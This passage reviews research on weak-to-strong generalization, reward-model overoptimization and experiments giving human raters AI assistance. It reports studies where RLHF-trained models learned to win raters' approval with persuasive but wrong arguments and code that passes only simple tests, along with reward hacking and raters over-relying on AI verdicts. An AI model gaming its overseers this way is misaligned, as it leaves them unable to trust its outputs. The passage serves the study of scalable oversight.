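In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) find that in the best case the learner's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the learner's to about a hundredth. In other cases they find no improvement over the teacher. In the model that Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyze in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, when data are plentiful the learner corrects the teacher's labels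 early on, but its performance can decline with further training.

More labels don't always help a learner surpass its teacher. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study misleading patterns, such as cows usually appearing in pastures and camels in deserts. If pictures that break the pattern are equally common in the teacher's training data and in the data it labels, the learner always surpasses the teacher once it has enough labels. If the proportions differ, the learner can fail to surpass the teacher even with unlimited labels.

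### Which assumptions decide the outcome

The hopeful results depend on a learner that can represent the truth but can't easily represent the teacher's mistakes. A more capable learner is more likely to be able to represent the truth, but it is also more likely to represent the mistakes easily. A strong language model, for example, should have little trouble representing a preference for long or confident answers.

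*BA-DPO* (2026) makes this precise for biases in comparisons. A bias that all raters share depends only on the question and the answer, so a model can learn it exactly as it would learn a real preference. The model cannot represent the part of a bias that varies between raters, because its input doesn't identify the rater. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may share biases because of those conditions. Hiring raters with different weaknesses should therefore help more than hiring additional raters with the same ones.

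The results also differ in who chooses the outputs. In the theory of weak teachers, the teacher labels a fixed set of examples, so the learner doesn't influence where the teacher's mistakes fall. In the selection model, the learner's outputs move toward whatever the rater overvalues. A rater who is right about most outputs can therefore teach well in the first setting but poorly in the second.

Developers can't always tell from the teacher's labels alone whether the learner has outperformed its teacher. Li and Cai construct two worlds with identical teacher labels and identical trained learners. In one, the learner's error is 1 point higher than its teacher's, and in the other it is 3 points lower. Without correct answers for comparison, no method can do better than a coin toss in the worst case at telling whether the learner has improved on its teacher. Small biases are also hard to detect.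 According to *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), the information each affected question provides about a bias scales with the square of the bias's size, so detecting a bias half as large takes about four times as many affected questions.

A developer can use a limited number of correct answers to decide how much to trust each of several teachers. Li and Cai show that the number needed depends on how many differences between the trained learners remain unresolved, not on how complex the learner is. With three teachers, there are at most two such differences. But the developer needs correct answers to questions like the ones the learner will face, and these are hardest to get where the learner outperforms the people who would check them.

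## Experiments that train models on judgments weaker than the learner

Developers often can't tell from a weak teacher's labels whether the learner has improved. Researchers can find out by choosing a task with known answers, training the learner on the weak judgments instead of those answers, and then using the answers to check whether it got better at the task or only at earning the teacher's approval.

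### Where reward and quality part

In an early experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human raters with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), because reliable human labels cost too much. This reference model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized a learner against each small model, and tracked how the reference model scored the learner's answers.

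Both scores rose at first. With more optimization, the small model's score kept rising while the reference score leveled off and then fell. The labels all agreed with the reference, so the decline came entirely from the small model's errors in approximating it.

When the learner simply generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, the gain in the reference score is close to

gain = d(α − βd)

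Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the learner's answers have drifted from the starting model's. When the learner picks the best of n answers, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The number α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, quality would peak when the learner chose the best of about 150 answers, and the gain would disappear at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d(α − β log d), but the learner had to drift further both to improve and to get worse.

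The point at which the two scores diverge therefore varies. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally led to better reference scores, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Reference scores peaked at almost the same drift for learners with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which suggests that the larger learner didn't exploit the reward model much sooner. This is mildly reassuring about learners that outperform their teachers, but the comparison covered only two model sizes, and Gao and colleagues thought both were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

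Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter reference to measure the benefit of additional comparisons. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest reference score achievable with each. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted some of the data just as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

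Both studies measure how poorly a reward model copies its teacher, but not what happens when the teacher is wrong. Gao and colleagues name this omission as the main limitation of their work.

### Raters with three minutes and raters with ten

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's work before and after training, to study teachers who make mistakes. In the reading task, the learner chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another learner wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed every official test, and there were 34 tests on average. Both learners were small, with about 7 billion parameters each.

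The learners trained on stand-ins for human judgment. For reading, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, a program earned reward by passing the two simplest official tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The correlation between this reward and raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one rater's verdicts and another's, and higher than the 0.49 between true correctness and raters' verdicts.

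The final judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each answer, and ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes for each program and could run it. They judged work on 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had produced it, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
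|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its results don't reflect a change in the mix of right and wrong answers. After training with the task-specific reward model, the raters did worse than chance.

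The verdicts also lost most of their value as a training signal. With the general reward model, about half of the reading answers were correct both before and after training. The error rates therefore imply that raters approved correct answers about 18 percentage points more often than wrong ones before training, but only about 4 points more often afterward. This gap is the quantity J, which determines the direction of learning in the simple model of rater error. It shrank even though the raters had not changed.

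Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on the trained model's programs. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more mistakes on the trained model's work. Their comments suggest that its arguments had become more consistent and seemed better supported, while its programs had become harder to read but more likely to pass simple tests. One wrong program passed all four of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones.

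Wen and colleagues also trained the learners on true correctness. Their accuracy improved, and raters accepted wrong outputs far less often than after training on the human-like rewards. So whether reinforcement learning makes a model misleading depends on the reward.

An obvious objection is that the raters had too little time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, and finishing one in three minutes would mean reading more than 1,200 words a minute, so the raters could only skim the text they were checking arguments against. Paid raters often work this way, but the experiment used only one time limit per task, so it doesn't show how much an extra half hour would have helped. It also didn't compare raters of different skill. The researchers dropped the weakest recruits after a trial round, including people who blindly agreed with the model, so an ordinary pool of raters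 would probably have done no better.

### A replication with the missing pages restored

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more damaging objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They inspected the training code and found that the learner had almost no chance to become accurate at the reading task. The code cut each story to roughly its first 482 tokens, and GPT-4o rated 86 to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the learner's argument, so they could reward how an argument sounded but could not check it against the story.

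When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward model, the learner ended up answering with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both the learner and the reward model the full story, switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that could fit it, and had the learner reason before answering.

| Version of the reading experiment | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
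|---|---|---|
| Original | About 52% | About 50% |
| Full stories and newer model | 49% | 72% |

With two possible answers, the original learner was guessing throughout. In the corrected version, reward and accuracy rose together.

Chandna and colleagues also ran the new model on stories cut as they were in the original experiment. Accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. They conclude that reward hacking had already disappeared, but only because they don't count a rising reward with stalled accuracy as reward hacking. The run does show that the full stories produced the gain in accuracy, and that the slight decline in accuracy in the original experiment may have depended on the model or prompt.

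Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the missing information was deliberate, since real raters also lack the time to check long texts. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper never mentions this, although it presents its training as standard practice. They are right that this undermines the paper's claim about ordinary training, because a developer who noticed that neither the learner nor the reward model could see the missing information would fix the problem.

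The measurements of people are more reliable. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and the raters in the original had the full passage and were still misled more often. The correction also removes the weakness under study, because a reward model given the whole story can check the work. The two reading experiments suggest that the same kind of training can teach a model to be persuasive when the teacher can't check its answers and accurate when the teacher can.

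The programming result has held up better so far, mainly because nobody has retrained that learner with the flaws fixed. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and a 384-token limit on the learner's output may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But the programming reward measured part of what mattered, since a program had to pass two real tests.

The learner was not better than people at the task in either version. In the original reading experiment, it was better than its raters only at getting their approval. It knew almost nothing about the stories, and people without time limits had supplied the correct answers.

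### Learners that surpass weak labels

Other experiments look much more hopeful. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human teacher with a small language model. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct answers, which gave them a ceiling. They then calculated

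share of gap recovered = (learner − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the learner reaches 70%, the learner has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. Learners beat their teachers in almost every combination of task and model size, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Share of gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of using a larger learner |
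|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest learners | Share rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% when the gap was small | Share fell |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Little benefit |

A different method helped on each task. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded the learner for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the largest learner, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, stepwise teaching helped, with each model teaching a slightly larger one. Stepwise teaching made no difference on the preference task, where additional training on the chat text itself, without labels, worked best but still left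 most of the gap.

The failure on preferences matters most for human feedback because this task trains a reward model. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to models that surpass people. Their evidence is indirect. They never optimized a learner against the resulting reward models, and the "correct answers" in this task were human preferences, so a learner that recovered the entire gap would only have matched the human labels, including any mistakes.

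The successes are also only indirect evidence, because the large models had already read vast amounts of text by people who could do these tasks. The weak labels may only have needed to indicate which task to perform. Burns and colleagues warn that abilities beyond human level may be harder to bring out this way, because no human text demonstrates them.

### Labels from the learner itself

A model that already knows more than its teacher might not need the teacher's labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tests this idea with a method called internal coherence maximization, in which the model labels its own training data.

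*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a scaled-up version that starts with the pretrained model's guesses for a set of unlabeled questions. An algorithm then resolves contradictions, such as two different results for the same sum, by keeping the most probable consistent combination of labels. Next it splits the data into parts and relabels each part with a copy of the model trained on the other parts, so a label survives if the other labels make it predictable. After removing contradictions again, it trains the model on the new labels and starts another round.

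According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this method and several related ones have matched training on correct labels while using only unlabeled questions and a pretrained model. If that also holds on tasks where people often make mistakes, a developer would get a better learner by discarding the human labels than by training on them.

The theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* helps explain both the success and its limits. Many sets of labels would fit a large model's training equally well, and the method selects the set to which the pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability. This works if the pretrained model's knowledge is more coherent than its errors. But a widespread misconception can also be consistent, so checking for contradictions would not expose it. A comparison with correct labels is also possible only on tasks where someone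 has them, so it can't show how the method performs where nobody knows the answer.

### Mistakes that are easy or hard to copy

The teachers' mistakes explain part of the difference between these experiments. In the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that larger learners reproduced the teacher's errors less often than smaller learners did, even though training pushed all of them to match its labels. A small model's errors seem to follow no pattern that a large model learns easily, at least during a short period of training. In another experiment, errors that were harder for the learner to imitate led to larger gains over the teacher.

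People's errors are probably easier to copy than a weak model's, and Burns and colleagues give this as one reason their setup may be too optimistic. The raters in Wen's study trusted coherent arguments and tested programs on simple cases. A reward with the same weaknesses gives the learner a consistent rule to follow, which is to make arguments coherent and programs pass simple tests.

Random mistakes changed the pattern of learning much less. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with 33.6% of the labels reversed, and the peak score still grew with the number of comparisons in much the same way, though the fit was slightly looser. These reversals were relatively harmless because wrong labels were more likely when the two answers' scores were close, so most mistakes fell on pairs where the choice mattered least. A rater who is consistently fooled by the worst answers would be a harder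 test.

### How hard training pushes

The amount of optimization also differed. Burns's learners were trained on a fixed set of labels, while Wen's kept generating new outputs and could shift toward ones the teacher misjudged.

Too much training on fixed labels can also do harm. When the gap between teacher and learner was large, Burns and colleagues often saw true accuracy rise and then fall before the learner had finished one pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against long training on weak labels, based on theory and experiments with language models. It concludes that the teacher needs to be well calibrated as well as accurate, meaning that its confidence should match how often it is right.

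In Gao's experiments, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model made the learner stop sooner but did not improve the reference score at any given amount of drift. Gao and colleagues expect collecting new comparisons as the learner changes to help more. Under their simplified assumptions, dividing the same total drift into k rounds, each with a freshly trained reward model, adds β · d · log k to the final score in reinforcement learning. They did not test this prediction, and it does not account for the raters' own errors.

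Aouad and colleagues offer a rule for how much drift is safe. In their model, the gain over the starting policy can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality among the answers, K is the drift measured as KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't raise this limit and may only exploit the reward model's errors. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more units of drift. The rule assumes that the comparisons come from a teacher whose mistakes are random, so with systematic errors the safe amount could be smaller.

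A developer needs some measure of success to decide when to stop training. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared stopping when the learner scored highest against the correct answers with stopping when it agreed most with the weak labels. Stopping based on the weak labels, which may be all a developer has once the learner surpasses people, reduced the share of the gap recovered by about 10 percentage points.

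## Trials that give human raters AI assistance

When raters miss mistakes, a developer can give them an AI assistant. The assistant might list possible errors in an answer, look up evidence or recommend a verdict. If it makes the raters more accurate, the learner gets better feedback.

A useful trial of AI assistance compares the assisted rater with the AI alone. Suppose a rater is right 60% of the time and an assistant is right 90% of the time. The rater can reach 90% just by copying the assistant, but then the developer could drop the rater and get the same labels for less money. People and AI achieve *complementarity* only if they are more accurate together than either is alone.

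### Critiques written by models

Early trials used models that point out flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to imitate people's critiques of summaries. They then asked raters to find flaws in summaries of long passages, either unaided or with eight of the model's critiques to adopt, edit or ignore. The model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the others, planting a flaw in some of them.

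Raters who saw the critiques reported about 50% more flaws than unaided raters and found 45% of the planted flaws, compared with 27%. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted raters' reports valid and 73% of the unaided raters' reports, so the extra reports were about as reliable as the rest. With more reports, false alarms also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

Saunders and colleagues compared assisted raters only with unaided raters, and did not measure how well the model's critiques would have done without raters filtering them. Most of the flaws that assisted raters reported came directly from the model, and raters edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

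The researchers had first tried to help raters compare two answers, the judgment used to train a reward model. Critiques written by people helped significantly, but the model's critiques produced only a small gain that could have been noise. The better-known result is about finding flaws, and finding more flaws does not guarantee a better choice between two answers.

Larger models wrote summaries in which people found fewer flaws, but they also wrote more helpful critiques of their own work. This suggests that critics can keep up with the learners they check. However, the models were often better at classifying a summary as flawed than at pointing out the flaw, and this gap did not clearly close as they grew. A model can therefore detect that something is wrong with a summary and still leave the problem out of its critique.

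McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, and trained CriticGPT on ratings of its critiques. It caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For ChatGPT's own bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human reviewers' in 63% of cases.

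This study also tested CriticGPT without a human reviewer. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique covered serious problems much more thoroughly than unaided reviewers, but no more thoroughly than CriticGPT alone. CriticGPT often reported bugs that did not exist or flagged trivial details, and the reviewers improved accuracy by deleting many of these comments. These reviewers still raised more false alarms than unaided reviewers.

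Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more false claims, so the researchers could adjust CriticGPT to favor catching bugs or avoiding false claims. McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance of the two produces the best learner. No setting of CriticGPT alone matched the teams of humans and CriticGPT on both. The humans and the model complemented each other in this sense, but how much that helps depends on how much harm false alarms do in training.

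They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem and a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique, the second rater found a serious problem in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when second raters reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques. This comparison overstates how much a critique helps someone reading a given answer, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. The critic is still useful for choosing which answers to recheck.

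McAleese and colleagues did not train a learner on the assisted ratings. They assume that catching more bugs would produce a better learner, but they warn that critics could remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones. A learner can pick up such systematic errors.

### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

Researchers need correct answers to score a trial, but the trial is meant to represent a future in which nobody has them. One solution is *sandwiching*, which uses a task where a model does better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts work with the model, and researchers then check their answers against the experts' answers.

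*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested a simple form of AI assistance. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model they knew could be wrong. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Others came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, and concerned stories of about 5,000 words that participants had only five minutes to consult.

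| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, best method of prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person chatting with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four such people voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone by about 10 points or more on each task. This is the clearest success among the early trials, but only four people took part in each task. Bowman and colleagues recruited five for each and left out the best one, who scored 84% on the exam questions or 89% on the story questions without help. Both of those people outperformed the AI, and the experiment needed participants who did worse than the AI on their own. Leaving them out makes it harder to see whether the assistant helps a strong rater.

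Participants learned the correct answer after each question, which someone supervising a more capable AI could not do. They may have used these answers to work out when to trust the assistant, although their average accuracy rose only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the trial.

The assistant also raised participants' average confidence on exam questions from 54% to 80%, slightly more than their accuracy justified. When the four people's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims because they didn't know enough about the subject to catch them.

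### What the participants already knew

Careful questioning may explain less of the exam result than it seems to. In a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and suggested that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the AI's answers to the rest.

A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. Suppose someone knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. Alone, they score about 57%, like Bowman's participants. If they copy the AI instead of guessing, and it is right on 57% of those questions, they score about 76%, close to the measured 75.4%. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the AI does equally well on questions people know and questions they don't.

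The conversations fit this explanation. On exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues found a larger difference in a second dataset from the same researchers, 3.6 against 5.8. If cross-examining the AI made people more accurate, longer conversations should have helped. But people probably also talk longer about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't prove that they were simply copying.

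Answering the questions you know and copying the AI's answers to the rest helps less as the AI improves. If the AI were right on 95% of the questions, a person who knew 43% of the answers could add only about 2 points. The strategy also gives the person no way to catch the AI's mistakes on unfamiliar questions.

On the story questions, by contrast, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. Participants often asked the AI for a quotation that supported its answer and then looked for it in the story. This tests the answer against a source the AI cannot change, and the person doesn't need to know the answer already.

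### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues studied what happens when people can't rely on their own knowledge by asking them about medicine, two branches of law, and Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, first alone and then after chatting with an AI. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI's own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four.

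Participants scored 55% unaided and 71% after the chat, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the AI's answer every time.

Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must also have missed about 100 questions that the AI had answered correctly. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI argued for the correct answer during the chat, so those successes owed little to human judgment. In another 40, participants caught the AI contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. Recchia and colleagues point out that neither method would work well against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

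Half the participants first read an AI-written argument for each answer, in a simple form of debate. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. They were significantly more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this analysis.

The second experiment gave people more time and a way to check the AI's claims. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All 106 saw a long answer from GPT-4 to each question, and 75% of these answers were right. One group also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up. Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI output.

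| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | – |
| AI's answer and online research | 74% | 4 points |
| AI's answer, research list and online research | 73% | 6 points |
| Online research only | 73% | 12 points |

The research list gave no significant benefit. Experts thought that only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to help a non-expert, so a better list might have helped more. But people who had 20 minutes and internet access also did no better than the AI they were checking.

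After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second wave, in which they earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A long answer can get most details right and still reach the wrong conclusion, and people may have counted each detail they confirmed as support for the conclusion.

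The spread of scores also suggests that people relied heavily on the AI. Those who saw its answers mostly scored close to its 75%, while the scores of the ten who worked without it varied much more. Two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw the AI's answers. This is only a hint that AI assistance can hold strong researchers back, because the group of ten was small and wasn't randomly assigned. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only the simple methods they tried and don't rule out better ones.

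### Sending only uncertain cases to people

In *hybridization*, the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest, so people need to be better than the AI only on the cases they receive.

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Raters judged whether each sentence was factually accurate. The AI rater broke a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and the researchers used its most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of correctly formatted runs that agreed with that verdict.

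The AI was much better than people overall but worse on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. On those, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. The benefit of sending these sentences to people is

gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

The 280 sentences were 14.6% of the total and people led by 10.8 points, so the gain was about 1.6 points.

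| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One unaided rater | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of unaided raters | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| Hybridization with unaided raters | 89.3% |
| Hybridization with raters who saw the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

Both versions of hybridization significantly beat the AI alone, which is the right comparison here. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it was among the best-performing cutoffs on these same sentences, so the measured gain is probably slightly larger than it would be on new ones. But a range of other cutoffs also beat the AI, so the result doesn't depend on that exact cutoff.

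### Why showing a verdict backfired

The AI was least reliable on the sentences it passed to people, so its help could easily have made them worse. Jain and colleagues compared nine displays of the assistant's output, each with a separate group of raters, against a group with no assistance. These are the results for seven of them on the 280 uncertain sentences:

| What raters saw | Effect when the AI's verdict was right | Effect when it was wrong |
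|---|---|---|
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No significant change |
| Verdict | More accurate | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
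| Two cases for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts together were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the AI was wrong, they over-relied on it and did significantly worse than unaided raters, even though the display warned that the AI's information could be misleading. The AI was wrong on about two in five of the sentences being rated, so the losses roughly canceled the gains.

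Search results and quotations were the only display that significantly improved accuracy across all 280 sentences. Raters who saw them were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's verdict was right, and 64.0% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters. With no verdict to copy, they had to decide what the quotations meant. The quotations could also be useful when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The researchers sorted sentences by whether the AI's verdict was correct, not by whether its evidence was good, so the result doesn't show that people resist misleading evidence.

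In the debate-style display, raters saw one case for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". This removed the over-reliance but also the benefit, and raters did significantly worse than those who saw only the search results and quotations. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the two cases. Each side made a single statement and could not answer the other, so this was a very limited form of debate.

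### Practice removed the benefit

The 91.3% result came from a later wave of the experiment that was open to people who had taken part before. The 89.3% result came from the first wave, when raters had less practice. Some of the 2-point gain may therefore come from experience rather than from the evidence. The evidence did help in the trial of different displays, which is a fairer test because all of its groups worked during the same period.

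In a final wave, unaided individual raters were 82.7% accurate on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Hybridization with the majority votes of these unaided raters reached 90.3%. Showing raters the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made them significantly less accurate than raters without help.

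Jain and colleagues did not test why this happened. One likely reason is that practiced raters had learned to find good sources themselves, so the assistant's quotations told them little new. The raters had also improved while the AI's verdicts on the uncertain sentences had not, so a rater who followed the AI was now more likely to replace a correct judgment with a wrong one. A developer who tested an assistant once on new raters and then kept using it could end up with worse labels than if the raters had worked alone.

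### A test across nine datasets

Fact-checking may be unusually well suited to hybridization. In a 2026 preprint, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested hybridization on questions from nine datasets covering general knowledge, factual search, reasoning, long texts and deception detection. More than 420 people recruited online answered the questions, as did GPT-5-mini, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken. The researchers excluded one dataset from the hybridization tests because the AI had answered 98.3% of it correctly.

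On the 952 remaining test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people 49.9%. The best rule for dividing the questions between the AI and people reached 69.3%. That gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone is about four questions, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their study was far too small to detect an effect of this size. The gain also comes from the best of several rules. However, they set their confidence cutoffs on separate questions, which makes their test stricter than that of the fact-checking researchers.

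Two things limited the gain. The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for dividing the questions between them would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the three deception datasets, it separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. The rules sent between 93% and 99% of questions to the AI.

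People and the AI tended to make different mistakes on some of these tasks. On Hidden Agenda, a dataset about deception, people scored 83.3% and the AI 81.7%, a difference of one question out of 60. People were better at detecting social manipulation, while the AI was better at detecting technical threats. A system that could distinguish these two kinds of case might do better than one that relied on the AI's confidence, but the researchers did not build such a system.

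They also tried two kinds of assistance on the questions where the AI was least confident. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Human accuracy on the 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, less than one point above the 37.7% the AI scored alone.

About two-thirds of the improvement came from questions that the AI had answered correctly, where people gained 17.4 points. Where the AI was wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Participants were offered two answers but tended to settle on the first and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

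The second method, subtask delegation, has the AI split a question into smaller ones, about nine on average. The AI answers those it is confident about, people answer the rest, and the AI combines the results. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and 10 points on factual searches, but fell by 41.7 points on a set of difficult science questions. These changes were measured on an average of only about 15 questions per dataset.

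The method got every question wrong on all three deception datasets. The task was to decide whether someone or something was behaving deceptively, but the AI wrote subtasks about the topic of the conversation instead. If a suspicious assistant was giving gardening advice, for example, the subtasks were about gardening. Raters were never asked about deception, so even excellent ones could not have corrected the result. Breaking work into pieces that people can judge is a common proposal for supervising AI that outperforms them, and this test shows that it can fail before anyone starts judging.

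### When the AI is already better

These trials are small and their results conflict, so a larger body of evidence is a useful comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, in which people worked with AI. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations tended to lose accuracy when making decisions but to improve when creating content, and rating a learner's output is a decision.

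The result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This suggests that assistance stops being worthwhile at about the point where a developer most needs it. But many of these experiments used older AI, and the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

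The more recent trials only partly follow this pattern. A positive number in the last column of the table means the combination beat the AI alone.

| Trial | AI's lead over people alone | Combination's lead over the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman, exam questions | 8 points | 10 points |
| Bowman, story questions | 18 points | 10 points |
| Recchia, chat about unfamiliar subjects | 20 points | −4 points |
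| Xu, two suggested answers on uncertain questions | 9 points | 1 point |
| Jain, evidence on uncertain sentences | −11 points | 24 points |

Jain's result fits the meta-analysis well. The researchers got by far the largest gain when they identified the cases where people were better than the AI and gave raters AI assistance on those cases. Part of that gain also came from comparing several raters' combined votes with the AI, and from the raters' extra practice.

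The gap between people and the AI was similar in Bowman's story questions and Recchia's chat experiment, but the results were opposite. Bowman's study had very few participants, so chance may explain some of the difference. It probably also matters that Bowman's participants could check a quotation against the story, while Recchia's had only the AI's replies and what they already knew. A person who is less accurate overall can still improve on an AI if they have an independent way to check it.

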